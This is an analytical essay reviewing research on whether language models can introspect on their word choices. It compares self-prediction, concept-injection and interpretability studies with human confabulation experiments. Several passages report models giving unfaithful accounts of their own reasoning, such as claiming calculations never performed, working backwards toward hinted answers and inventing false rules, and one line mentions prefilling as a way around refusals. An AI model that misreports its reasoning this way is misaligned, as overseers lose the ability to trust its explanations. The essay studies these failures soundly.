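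Song and colleagues fitted a regression across all 21 models to predict how well A's reports correlate with B's probabilities. It used the similarity between A's and B's measured preferences, plus an adjustment for how the two models are related. The adjustment was zero when A and B were the same model, so privileged access should have made it negative for all other pairs. It was close to zero for siblings and for base and instruct versions of one model (0.002 to 0.020), and positive for more distantly related and unrelated models (0.048 to 0.089). After accounting for similarity, A's reports therefore matched other models slightly better than they matched A. Restricting the analysis to models with at least 70 billion parameters did not reveal a same-model advantage either.

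A separate experiment on grammar had the same outcome. The models compared 1,048 pairs of sentences, most with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and the main analysis used the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed most. Correlations between reported and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, and there was again no same-model advantage. In models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more accurately than answers did, while in larger models the answers were more accurate. This would be surprising if the answers simply reported the probabilities.

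### How much the null result rules out

The control for similarity can hide the very access it should detect. Suppose that model A reads its own log odds and reports them with some random error that has nothing to do with any other model. Write r for a correlation. Then, for any model B,

r(A's reports, B's preferences) = r(A's reports, A's preferences) × r(A's preferences, B's preferences).

The correlation with B is exactly proportional to the similarity between the models, so a regression that already includes similarity will show no additional effect of A and B being the same model. Even a model that reported its log odds perfectly would show no same-model effect, because its reports would match B exactly as well as its preferences do.

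The comparison between siblings avoids the regression but has little statistical power. If two siblings' preferences correlate at 0.98 (an assumed figure) and a model's reports correlate with its own preferences at 0.36, the formula predicts an advantage of 0.36 × 0.02, or about 0.007. The Wikipedia set shows roughly that advantage, but a difference this small could easily arise by chance, so the comparison can't distinguish noisy access from no access.

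The low correlations are better evidence that the models lacked good access to their own preferences, or at least made poor use of it in their answers. A correlation of 0.36 means that the measured preference accounts for about 13% of the variation in an OLMo model's reports. In the sets without right answers, it accounts for about 3%. The positive adjustments for unrelated models also suggest that the answers rely partly on general knowledge of which word fits, since such knowledge would bring the answers closer to any competent model.

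These OLMo models, however, were all base models, which are not trained to answer questions. The other models date from 2024, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. The forced choice also adds a step, because the model has to compare the words and then convert the result into a number, although a few of the prompts asked for the word itself. The words in each pair also had similar frequencies but not similar meanings. With "marriage" and "fielder", one word is plainly wrong, and in a string of random words neither is right. With a pair like "walk" and "move", both words often fit, so knowing English would help less than in the Wikipedia set, and the context would still make sense.

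A more sensitive test would look only at where two similar models differ. The observer could pick contexts in which A favours "walk" much more than B does, and check whether A's reported preference for "walk" exceeds B's by a similar amount. Comparing the differences would cancel out what the models share, including their knowledge of English. A base model and its instruct version would differ more than siblings do, but they also differ in how well they answer questions, which would complicate the comparison.

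### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues did find that models had an advantage in predicting their own answers, after training them for the task. They embedded a prompt in a question beginning "Suppose you were asked the following" and asked for some property of the answer, such as its second character or whether it would be the option that makes more money. Asking for a property kept the model from just answering the embedded prompt. The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers then ran the prompt on its own to see what the model actually answered.

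Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 26.4%, about the same as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, they reached 49.4% and 48.5% on datasets left out of training.

The most important comparison is between a model's predictions of itself and those of a different model trained on the same behaviour. GPT-4o was right 31.8% of the time when trained to predict Llama, and Llama was right 36.6% of the time when trained to predict GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More examples probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because when Binder and colleagues varied the amount of data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama barely improved beyond 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. But for GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction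 was only 0.8 percentage points.

The trained models could also predict probabilities, which is closer to reporting a word preference. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter with a probability of 70%. Each training example gave only the model's most likely answer. Even so, on sequences of animals, training reduced the average error of Llama's predictions about itself from 23.0 to 8.7, whereas the error when one model predicted another was still 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

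In another experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behaviour and trained it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. This also changed its behaviour on other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. For questions about the first word of its answer, the figures were 43.6% and 22.5%. Of all these results, this one comes closest to showing grounded reports of a word choice, because changing the model's tendencies also changed its predictions of them.

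### Knowing which word without knowing why

Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model may first compute "Fuji" as it ordinarily would and then extract the "u". This would explain why the predictions changed along with the behaviour, since the same weights produce both. It would also explain why the trained GPT-4o did not beat the baseline when predicting the third word of its answer, and why models struggled to name the main character of a story they would write. Those properties depend on words that the model would normally write first, so it would have to work out a longer passage internally. These failures aren't inevitable, since Claude had represented "rabbit" before it began the line ending in that word, but a rhyme may be easier to plan than a whole opening paragraph.

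Song and colleagues object that Binder and colleagues did not control for how similar the models were. GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways, and a model very similar to Llama might have predicted Llama's behavior just as well as Llama did. That seems plausible if Llama makes its predictions by simulating itself, because a very similar model would produce nearly the same simulation. Such a result would undermine the claim that Llama had access to something no other model could have, even though Llama's predictions would be just as accurate. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation counts as privileged access, but they note that self-simulation doesn't require a model to represent its own states.

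A model can predict that it would write "walk" rather than "move" by internally continuing "When the rain stopped they began to", much as a person can find out how a tune goes by humming it. This simulation doesn't show why the model prefers "walk". If the cause were a representation of travellers as having bodies, the simulation would reproduce its effect on the word without revealing it. So even very accurate self-prediction wouldn't show that the model could report a disposition behind the preference. Binder and colleagues also found that models couldn't detect biases toward particular opinions in their own answers, and that training on self-prediction didn't consistently improve their results on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training task.

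### Predicting the k-th word

More recent models can predict some of their own words without special training. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave ten models creative-writing questions and asked each, without thinking step by step, to name the k-th word of the answer it would normally give. Llama 3.3 70B named the right word 60.4% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast 57.0%, GPT-4o 55.8% and Hermes 4 405B 38.2%. Newer models didn't necessarily do better, as Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 42.6% and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.0%.

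These scores look much better than Binder and colleagues' results for the third word, but they are hard to interpret. The main text gives the range of k as 1 to 10, the appendix gives it as 1 to 3, and the scores aren't broken down by position. First words are often easy to guess, since many answers start with "The" or "Once", and the prompt used "The" as its example of a correctly formatted answer. Without a baseline that always guesses the most common word at each position, we can't tell how much of the 60% reflects self-knowledge.

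Naphade and colleagues compared models' predictions of themselves with other models' predictions of them, and found that the self-predictions were more accurate (p = 0.021). That result pools all the tasks in their benchmark, which also includes guessing a secret word from clues and recognizing which of several prompts led to an answer, so it doesn't show that models have an advantage in predicting their own k-th word. They also didn't control for similarity between models, so the objection to Binder and colleagues' comparison applies here too.

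They also tried to show how such an ability could arise from ordinary training. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 500 questions so that the first or second word of each answer was one of 50 randomly chosen labels. When they asked the model what its first or second word would be, it tended to name the label it had learned to produce, although it had never seen such a question in training. But they allowed it to output only the 50 labels. Training had made each question's label more likely to follow that question, and this may have carried over when the same question appeared inside a longer prompt. In that case, the model would answer correctly without treating the prompt as a question about itself.

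The study's longest-range prediction task asked GPT 5.2 to predict its own decisions on 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two options. The researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each option over ten runs with written reasoning. They also asked it, without written reasoning, either to give probabilities immediately or to predict what it would conclude after thinking the problem through. Its predictions were closer to the averaged probabilities than its immediate answers were, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

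This may mean the model has some idea of where its reasoning leads. But the measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a prompt that only made the model more cautious would also improve the score. For example, if the reasoned answers average 50–50, an immediate answer of 99–1 has a divergence of about 1.61, while a more cautious prediction of 70–30 has one of about 0.09. Having other models predict GPT 5.2's conclusions from the same prompt would help show whether the improvement comes from caution or self-knowledge. GPT 5.2 dates from late 2025, so later models might do better or worse.

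## Stated reasons and actual causes

A model that can predict its own word choices may still explain them wrongly, and only someone who knows the actual cause can detect the error. Psychologists had the same problem when studying people's explanations of their own behavior, and they solved it by introducing the cause themselves.

### Why students said "Tide"

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorize word pairs. Some pairs were cues meant to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, the researchers expected students who had learned "ocean–moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, on average doubling the share of students who gave the target word from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall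 nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

This resembles the "walk" case because the speaker used a word where others would have worked and gave a fluent reason that left out a known influence. But the numbers limit what we can conclude about any one student. If 10% would have said "Tide" anyway, about half of the students who said it after learning the cue didn't need the cue. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that a cue may have been necessary for an answer but not sufficient, so the factor a student named could have mattered more.

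When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson checked these reports by calculating, for each target word, the ratio of students who reported an influence to students the cue had influenced. They estimated the second number by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the word from the number of cued students who did. They took the range of ratios, from 0 to 244%, as a reason to doubt that the reports reflected awareness. However, each ratio depends on very few people. If about half the students had learned each cue, a rise from 10% to 20% in the share giving the target word means that the cue influenced only about four students. Even a ratio of 100% could hide errors, because the students who reported an influence might not be the ones the cue had influenced.

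The better evidence comes from observers who hadn't taken part. Nisbett and Wilson described the study to them and asked how likely each cue was to affect each answer. The observers' judgements correlated positively with the students' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the cues' actual effects. So the students probably explained their answers as an outsider would, by thinking of what usually brings a detergent to mind.

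On this theory, people should be right whenever the plausible cause is the actual one, and an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this. Women read a job application and judged the applicant, while the researchers varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The participants' reports of how the details had affected their judgement of her intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. But the guesses of observers who had read only a one-line description of each detail correlated at 0.98. The participants' reports of how the details had affected how much they liked her correlated at −0.31 with the actual effects and at 0.89 with the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

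### Better questions, better answers

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that this position can't be falsified, because it treats false reports as confirmation and true ones as good guesses. The comparison with observers largely answers that objection, since reports more accurate than the observers' would count against the theory. Smith and Miller's reanalysis of the job-application data is harder to dismiss. The original analysis averaged over participants, which hides whether each woman knew what had influenced her. According to MacCoun's *In Search of Introspection* (1983), Smith and Miller compared each participant's reports with her own ratings and found small but significant correlations.

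Later studies disagreed. MacCoun describes one by Wright and Rip, in which 140 high school students and their parents ranked 32 imaginary colleges, then estimated how much each feature had mattered to themselves and to the rest of the family. People were significantly more accurate about themselves than about their relatives. In a study by Weiss and Brown, women who had recorded their mood every day for two months misjudged what had affected it, and observers gave almost the same answers as the women did. The college task showed people many combinations of features, so they may have learned about their preferences by watching their own rankings.

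Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report information they have attended to if someone asks soon enough and in the right way. If they never attended to it, they have to infer an answer. A student who had learned the word pair "ocean–moon" had no memory of answering without it, so could not remember what difference it had made.

Ericsson and Simon also discuss experiments similar to the detergent one. People who have learned to pair A with B and then B with C find it easier to pair A with C. In early studies, participants seemed unaware that B had helped them. But when Dean and Martin (1966) showed each A again and asked exactly what had come to mind, most participants reported at least one linking word from the earlier lists. Fewer did so after ten extra rounds of practice, which suggests that the link had become automatic. "Ocean–moon–tide" is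 a similar chain, and the students might have reported more of it if they had been asked what came to mind instead of why they gave their answer.

A person asked "why" may also answer a different question from the one intended. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied it mattered. *Stranger than Fiction* points out that position may have made one pair look brighter. A person who cited its brightness would then have reported their reason correctly, even though the stockings were identical. Another person may have thought the interviewer wanted a justification rather than a cause. A person confabulated, in the sense used here, only if they didn't know what had influenced them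 and supplied a cause anyway. *The perspectival shift* adds that even a fully self-aware person could hardly list every minor influence on a choice.

*Introspection illusion* notes that Wilson conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far. The narrower claim that people often report plausible theories in place of causes has lasted, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) still treats it as established. The clearest support comes from experiments in which researchers secretly replaced the face a person had just chosen with one they had rejected. Many people missed the switch and explained why they had chosen the new face. They never made that choice, so their explanations can't have come from its cause.

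### Carrying the 1

Researchers can look inside the network for the cause of a model's answer. Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying, but Anthropic found that it had used two parallel paths instead.

Suppose the path for the sum's rough size places it in the nineties, and the path for the last digit finds that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Only 95 meets both conditions, so together the paths give an exact answer. They can run at the same time, and neither needs a carried digit. Claude's account is therefore partly right, because the last digits do determine the 5, but the sequence of steps it describes is the method taught in school.

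Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even on short prompts, and can introduce artifacts. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the parallel paths contribute than that the network does nothing like carrying elsewhere. Still, Claude would presumably describe carrying the 1 however the network added the numbers, since that is how people explain addition, so its explanation is not evidence of how the network did it.

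Anthropic found that the reasoning Claude wrote out before an answer was not always a true account of how it reached that answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it had taken the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, and the researchers found a representation of that step. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't easily compute, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to the hinted answer. A reader who saw only the text would have had trouble telling these cases apart.

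### What a true answer would look like

The rhyming couplet gives a better idea of how a model could answer "Why that word?" correctly. After the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It had represented "rabbit" before it reached the end of the line. The researchers had instead expected it to write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, with one path making sure that the last word made sense and another that it rhymed.

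A true answer to "Why 'rabbit'?" would therefore be something like "I had 'rabbit' in mind before I started the line, because it rhymes with 'grab it' and goes with the carrot, and I wrote the rest to get there." The early representation of "rabbit" supports the claim about timing, and the experiments support the claim about causation, because altering the plan changed the line's ending. The plan would also help explain earlier words such as "starving", though a reader might never think to look for their cause in a later word.

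Nisbett and Wilson would not have been surprised if a person could give this answer. They thought people knew their plans, sensations and evaluations quite well, and lacked access mainly to the processes behind them. Ericsson and Simon likewise expected people to be able to report intermediate results they were attending to. Whether a model can do the same is a separate question, but a model that has planned to write "rabbit" at least has something definite to report. A model that slightly favours "walk" at a single position, without any plan, has much less to report.

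Anthropic doesn't report asking Claude about the couplet. If Claude had said that "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it", this would have been true, but anyone who read the two lines could have said it. The line ending in "habit" would be a harder test, because the researchers partly caused it by suppressing "rabbit", and nothing in the couplet shows this.

### Moves without rules

*LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to teach new skills to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Unlike addition, these skills mostly had no ready-made explanation for the models to imitate. The researchers trained the models to answer in a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers), without writing out any steps first. They then asked the models to justify their answers and, in a separate conversation, to explain the rules of most of the tasks.

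In one task, the model answered with a single word whose cause was known. The prompt contained a table that matched Greek letters with numbers and another that matched numbers with colours. Given two letters, the model had to subtract the smaller of their numbers from the larger and name the colour that went with the result. If alpha was 9 and beta was 4, the answer was the colour listed for 5. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and the tables changed every time, so the model had to learn the step from examples.

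A correct explanation would have been weak evidence of introspection even here, because anyone who saw the tables and the answer "blue" could have looked up the number for blue and noticed that it was the difference between the other two.

Another task was an invented game called Hot Square Capture. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and moves it one square at a time, horizontally or vertically. A piece can capture only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern. Both models learned to play, but their explanations did not improve to match, according to a grader (Claude Haiku 4.5) that had the true rules. One explanation gave a nonexistent rule that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot. Chess produced similar failures, but the longer training for chess had also damaged the models' general ability to talk about the game, so those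 failures are weaker evidence about whether the models had access to the causes of their moves.

In an apparent exception, models that learned to put four to eight numbers in ascending order could usually state that rule, although they sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically or by length. They could have inferred the rule, because the sorted list was in front of them when they justified an answer, and ascending order is the first thing most people would guess. Correct answers were misleading in a variant of the colour task, where the hidden step was addition instead of subtraction. The trained model often stated the rule correctly, but the researchers later realized that it had guessed addition about as often before any training.

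They also trained both models on Hot Square Capture with reinforcement learning, this time letting them write out their reasoning before each move. The models learned to play, but their reasoning was often incoherent and neither could state the correct rules. So a model can write something that looks like deliberation and then make a good move without describing what makes the move good.

These were small models with very narrow training. Some could sort a list but had trouble inserting a new number into an already sorted list, and knowledge this narrow may be unusually hard to put into words. A favourite word that appears in many kinds of text might be easier to report.

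### How a false reason arises

When somebody asks a model "Why did you write 'walk'?", its context contains both the sentence and the question. People in the training text explain their word choices in terms of precision, rhythm and vividness, so the model is already likely to give a similar reason. It can then generate one that fits the sentence. For example, "walk" is more concrete than "move", so the model answers, "I wanted a concrete verb."

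Later training would tend to reinforce such answers. A person who rates the explanation can see that "walk" is concrete but can't see what raised its logit. Raters therefore favour plausible explanations, whether or not they are true. None of this requires the model to use a record of the earlier computation or to intend to deceive anyone. The explanation may happen to be correct, if the model favoured "walk" because of a general leaning toward concrete verbs.

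Once the model has given a reason for a word choice, that reason becomes part of the context. A model that has just claimed to prefer concrete verbs may write more of them to stay consistent. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes something similar in people, whose moral attitudes shifted durably after researchers secretly switched their answers in a survey. If an observer asks why the model chose "walk" and then sees "grip" and "whisper" in the next paragraph, those verbs don't confirm the stated preference. The observer needs to check for it in a separate conversation where nobody has asked the question.

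### Asking a second model

Researchers could adapt Nisbett and Wilson's use of observers by giving a second model the whole conversation and asking it why the first one wrote "walk". If both models give the same explanation, the first model's answer is no evidence that it has special access to the causes of its word choice, though the answer may still be true. A different explanation isn't evidence of special access on its own either, because the first model may have made a different mistake. The comparison is informative only when the researchers know the cause and can score both answers against it.

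One way to know the cause of a word choice is to plant it, as with "ocean–moon". Researchers could insert an unrelated passage containing "walk" early in a conversation, then compute the probability of "walk" at the later gap with and without the passage. Unlike a student, who can answer for the first time only once, a network can run on both versions, which removes much of the uncertainty in the human studies.

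Suppose, with invented figures, that the passage raises the probability of "walk" from 0.2 to 0.4 in some conversations and leaves it at 0.4 in others. After the first model writes "walk", the researchers ask it and the second model whether the passage influenced the choice. Both models can see the passage, so a yes alone is little evidence of introspection. But if the first model says yes much more often in the conversations where the probability rose, and the second model can't tell which ones those are, the first model has information that the second did not get from the text. Even then, because the word is sampled at random, the most accurate answer in those conversations is that the passage doubled the chance of "walk".

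The second model has to be good at interpreting text and should have as much knowledge of language models as the first, or it will be too easy to outperform. It also helps to test a fresh copy of the first model that is given the conversation only as a quotation. If the first model does better than its copy, it may be using results stored when it wrote the word. If both do equally well and outperform the second model, the advantage more likely comes from their shared weights.

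*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) sets a similar standard for training people to introspect. More accurate reports after training show better introspective access only if the trainees haven't just become better at inferring what probably happened.

### When the model says it does not know

"I don't know why I wrote that" is also a self-report, and it can be false. People give this answer much more readily to some questions than to others. Nisbett and Wilson note that people who have just recalled their mother's maiden name usually can't say how they did it, except that it came to them. People have reasons ready when asked why they chose a particular detergent as an example. They may not know the cause any better, but they have heard explanations for preferring a brand.

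Pressing for an explanation can produce a false one. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a rule that did not fit the patterns. An observer who keeps asking a model why it chose "walk" may likewise get a false explanation.

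In Anthropic's study, researchers found a circuit in Claude that is on by default and makes the model say it lacks the information to answer. When a question mentions something familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a representation of known entities suppresses this circuit. For the unknown name "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays on and Claude declines to answer. If a name is familiar but Claude knows nothing else about the person, the circuit may still switch off, and Claude makes up an answer. Asking a model why it chose "walk" might cause the same error, because the word and the subject of style are familiar even if the cause of the choice is not. This is a conjecture, since the experiments concerned facts about people.

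Before Llama and gpt-oss-20b learned Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning, both said they did not know the rules, which was true because the researchers had invented the game. After training, Llama began to state false rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it knew none. Its denial may have been accurate about what it could put into words, but the answer had not changed with training, so it did not reflect what the model had learned.

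A commenter on the post suggested that a model may learn a rule either as a trait of its assistant persona or as a reflex the persona knows nothing about. If it is a reflex, the persona could fairly say "I don't know" even though the network has learned the rule.

The model may also give this disclaimer because it was trained to be modest, whether or not it has access to the cause. One test is to vary how obvious the cause is. In some conversations, the user could tell the model to use "walk". If the model still says it doesn't know why it chose the word, it is repeating a formula. If it cites the instruction but says "I don't know" when the cause lies in its training, it is at least distinguishing the two cases, though it could do that just by reading the conversation.

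A model that answers "I don't know" when asked what caused its word choice may still be able to pick the cause from a list. To test this, researchers can offer it four possible causes, one of them real, and ask it to guess. Suppose that over 400 such questions the model picks the real cause 40% of the time, and an equally capable second model reading the same text picks it 26% of the time, where chance is 25%. The 14-point gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The first model's "I don't know" would then have understated what it could report. If both models scored 40%, the first would only have shown that it could guess from the text.

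Researchers with access to the network could also suppress the representations behind "can't answer" and see what the model says instead. When Anthropic did this and asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognize, Claude quite consistently claimed that he played chess. If a model treated this way gave the true cause of its choice of "walk" more often than a second model did, it had some introspective access that its earlier "I don't know" concealed. If it invented a reason, as Claude invented the chess, "I don't know" was probably accurate.

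## Whether a model can tell that it meant a word

A model that can't say why it wrote "walk" may still be able to say whether it meant to. People can often do this. For example, someone who says "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday" may notice the slip without knowing its cause. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published online in October 2025), Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether the company's Claude models can do something similar. His experiment resembles the "walk" case, except that the model had not chosen the word he asked about.

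### Putting a word in the model's mouth

Some services let users write part of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and told them to say immediately what word they thought about when reading it. He then prefilled the answer with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

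This answer is correct, but it isn't evidence of introspection, because any reader can see that "bread" has nothing to do with a clock. The model may have reread the sentence and worked out what it would have said. Or it may have compared "bread" with what it had computed before the word appeared, since the cache still holds intermediate results from that point. Lindsey tested whether the earlier computation mattered by changing it while keeping the text the same.

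He did this by concept injection. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded the activations at one layer just before Claude answered the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words:

v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words).

He then added a multiple of this pattern to the activations h at each token of the sentence about the clock:

h′ = h + s × v(bread),

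where s, the strength, ranged from 1 to 16. The injection stopped at the end of the sentence, before the prefilled word.

Lindsey repeated this for 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer said the word was intended or unintended. When he injected the concept that matched the prefilled word, Claude Opus 4.1 said the word was unintended significantly less often. The effect appeared only when he injected the concept within a certain range of layers, and it was strongest slightly past the middle of the network.

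Two controls make this result more convincing. Lindsey also injected the concept of a different random word, to check that the effect depended on the match and not on the disturbance alone. When he injected the matching concept during the later question instead of during the sentence, the model still disowned the word, so a general inclination to approve of bread while answering can't explain the result. He also measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, in case the injection had overwritten the text.

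Of the nine released Claude models that Lindsey tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effects, and many of the others showed smaller ones. The small effects may be partly noise, because he reports each model's largest reduction over all layers and strengths. For example, if a model disowned 90% of the words whatever was injected, and the search covered 50 combinations of layer and strength with 50 trials each, chance alone could make the best combination look about ten percentage points better than the control. This is less of a concern for Opus 4.1, because its effect was concentrated in neighbouring layers.

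### What the model consults

The conversation contained the same words with and without the injection, but the model's answer changed. Its judgement about whether it meant a word can therefore depend on its earlier internal states, not only on the text.

When Lindsey inserted a word into Claude's response, Claude usually denied having meant it. But when Lindsey also altered Claude's internal activations from before that word, Claude would claim it had meant the word. People make a similar mistake when they defend choosing a face they didn't pick.

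The contents of that record are less clear. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads (the units that carry out attention within a layer) compare the word in the answer with the word the network had predicted. The query would represent the word that appeared, and the stored key would represent the word the network expected. Such a check would be useful to a model because people use prefilling to get around refusals.

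But the injection may also have changed how the model interprets the sentence. If the stored states for the clock sentence now partly represent bread, "bread" is a reasonable answer even if the network never predicted it. The model's ability to repeat the sentence doesn't rule this out, because a model can copy words correctly while associating them with something else. A test would be to ask the model, after the same injection, whether the sentence has anything to do with bread. If it answers yes, it may have accepted the word because it misread the sentence rather than because it remembered an intention.

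When Claude accepted the prefilled word, it also made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind. In one case the explanation was so strange that Claude backed away from its claim. So a single answer can contain both a judgement that depends on earlier internal states and a made-up reason for that judgement.

### Noticing an injected thought

In his best-known experiment, Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently and said that it noticed a thought before naming the right concept. The order mattered because a model that named the concept first could have found out about the thought by reading its own answer.

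Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. To check whether the injections simply made the model agreeable, Lindsey also asked 20 unrelated questions whose right answer was no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The injections did not make the model say yes to these more often.

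Another possibility is that the injected concept made the model more likely to talk about, say, dust, and that claiming to detect a thought was the easiest way to bring it up. To rule this out, Lindsey changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing would also talk about a concept, one of its choice. The success rate was 18% in 50 trials, which also suggests that the original 20% was not a lucky result of the search over layers and strengths.

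The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without mentioning injections, the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. Base models often reported thoughts that had not been injected and did no better than chance overall.

One of the failures resembles the puzzle about "walk" more closely than the successes do. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the model's choice of words, even though the model denied detecting it. Someone reading the answer could have guessed the model's internal state better than the model did.

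### Detecting without identifying

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. They counted detection and identification separately. Among Qwen's coherent answers, the share that reported an injection ranged from 3.6% to 53.9% depending on the layer, but the share that named the right concept never exceeded 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for identification. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, but there were only 30 of these trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero reports in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 10%, so the lowest detection rates are weak evidence that the model detected anything.

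Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of these guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. When prompted only to "Name a word", Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. It seems to have detected that something was odd and then guessed a word it would have produced anyway.

Even the correct guesses may not come from introspection. Adding the pattern for "bread" to a model's activations makes it more likely to talk about bread, whether or not it has noticed anything. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen reported injections almost as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the answer, after about 15 to 43 words depending on the layer, compared with about 12 for wrong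 guesses. Both results suggest that the continuing injection gradually pushed the model toward the right word. Lindsey himself finds it unsurprising that a model can name the concept once it has noticed an injection, and thinks the noticing needs explaining.

In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald also prefilled a word, replacing the "Ok" in the model's acknowledgment of the instructions with the concept they were going to inject, such as "Bread". Without an injection, neither model took the out-of-place word as a sign of one. With an injection, the word helped the models identify the concept more than it helped them detect that something had happened. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct identification rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest increase in detection at any layer was from 22.7% to 34.1%.

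Detection is also less reliable than the clean control trials suggest. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than that, and Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models introspect. But part of the detection rate at these settings presumably reflects a tendency to say yes to strange questions.

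Their conclusion that the models detect an injection without access to its content doesn't directly apply to the prefilled word. Lindsey's model accepted "bread" more readily after an injection of "bread" than after an injection of another concept, and detecting only that something was wrong could not explain that difference. Judging whether it meant "bread" is also easier for the model than naming an injected thought, because it only has to compare a given word with what it has stored, not produce the word itself. People can likewise recognize names they can't recall. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, because injecting at the layer that worked best for reported thoughts had no effect on whether Opus 4.1 disowned a prefilled word.

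### Injected thoughts and suggestive prompts

Singh and colleagues ask what the models are detecting. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual only in trials with an injection, so a model that merely noticed something unusual would score as well as one that noticed an intervention on its activations.

To separate the two, they added a condition that pushed the model toward a concept with a prompt instead of altering its activations directly. The prompt was "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." When the models could report only an injected thought or nothing unusual, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B detected many real injections and rarely reported one in ordinary trials, much as Claude had. But both models also reported injections after the suggestive prompt.

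The limited choices partly explain that mistake, since the prompt had put the concept into the model's processing and no other available answer described this. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer, that the text had manipulated the model. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injected thought" too often, while Qwen tended to choose the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the test with two answers and failed the one with three.

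The failure undermines the literal content of the report, since a model that says "I detect an injected thought" may be justified in saying only "something here is unusual". It doesn't prove that the models have no access to their own states. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its states correctly without knowing where they came from. People make this kind of mistake when they take something they once read for their own idea.

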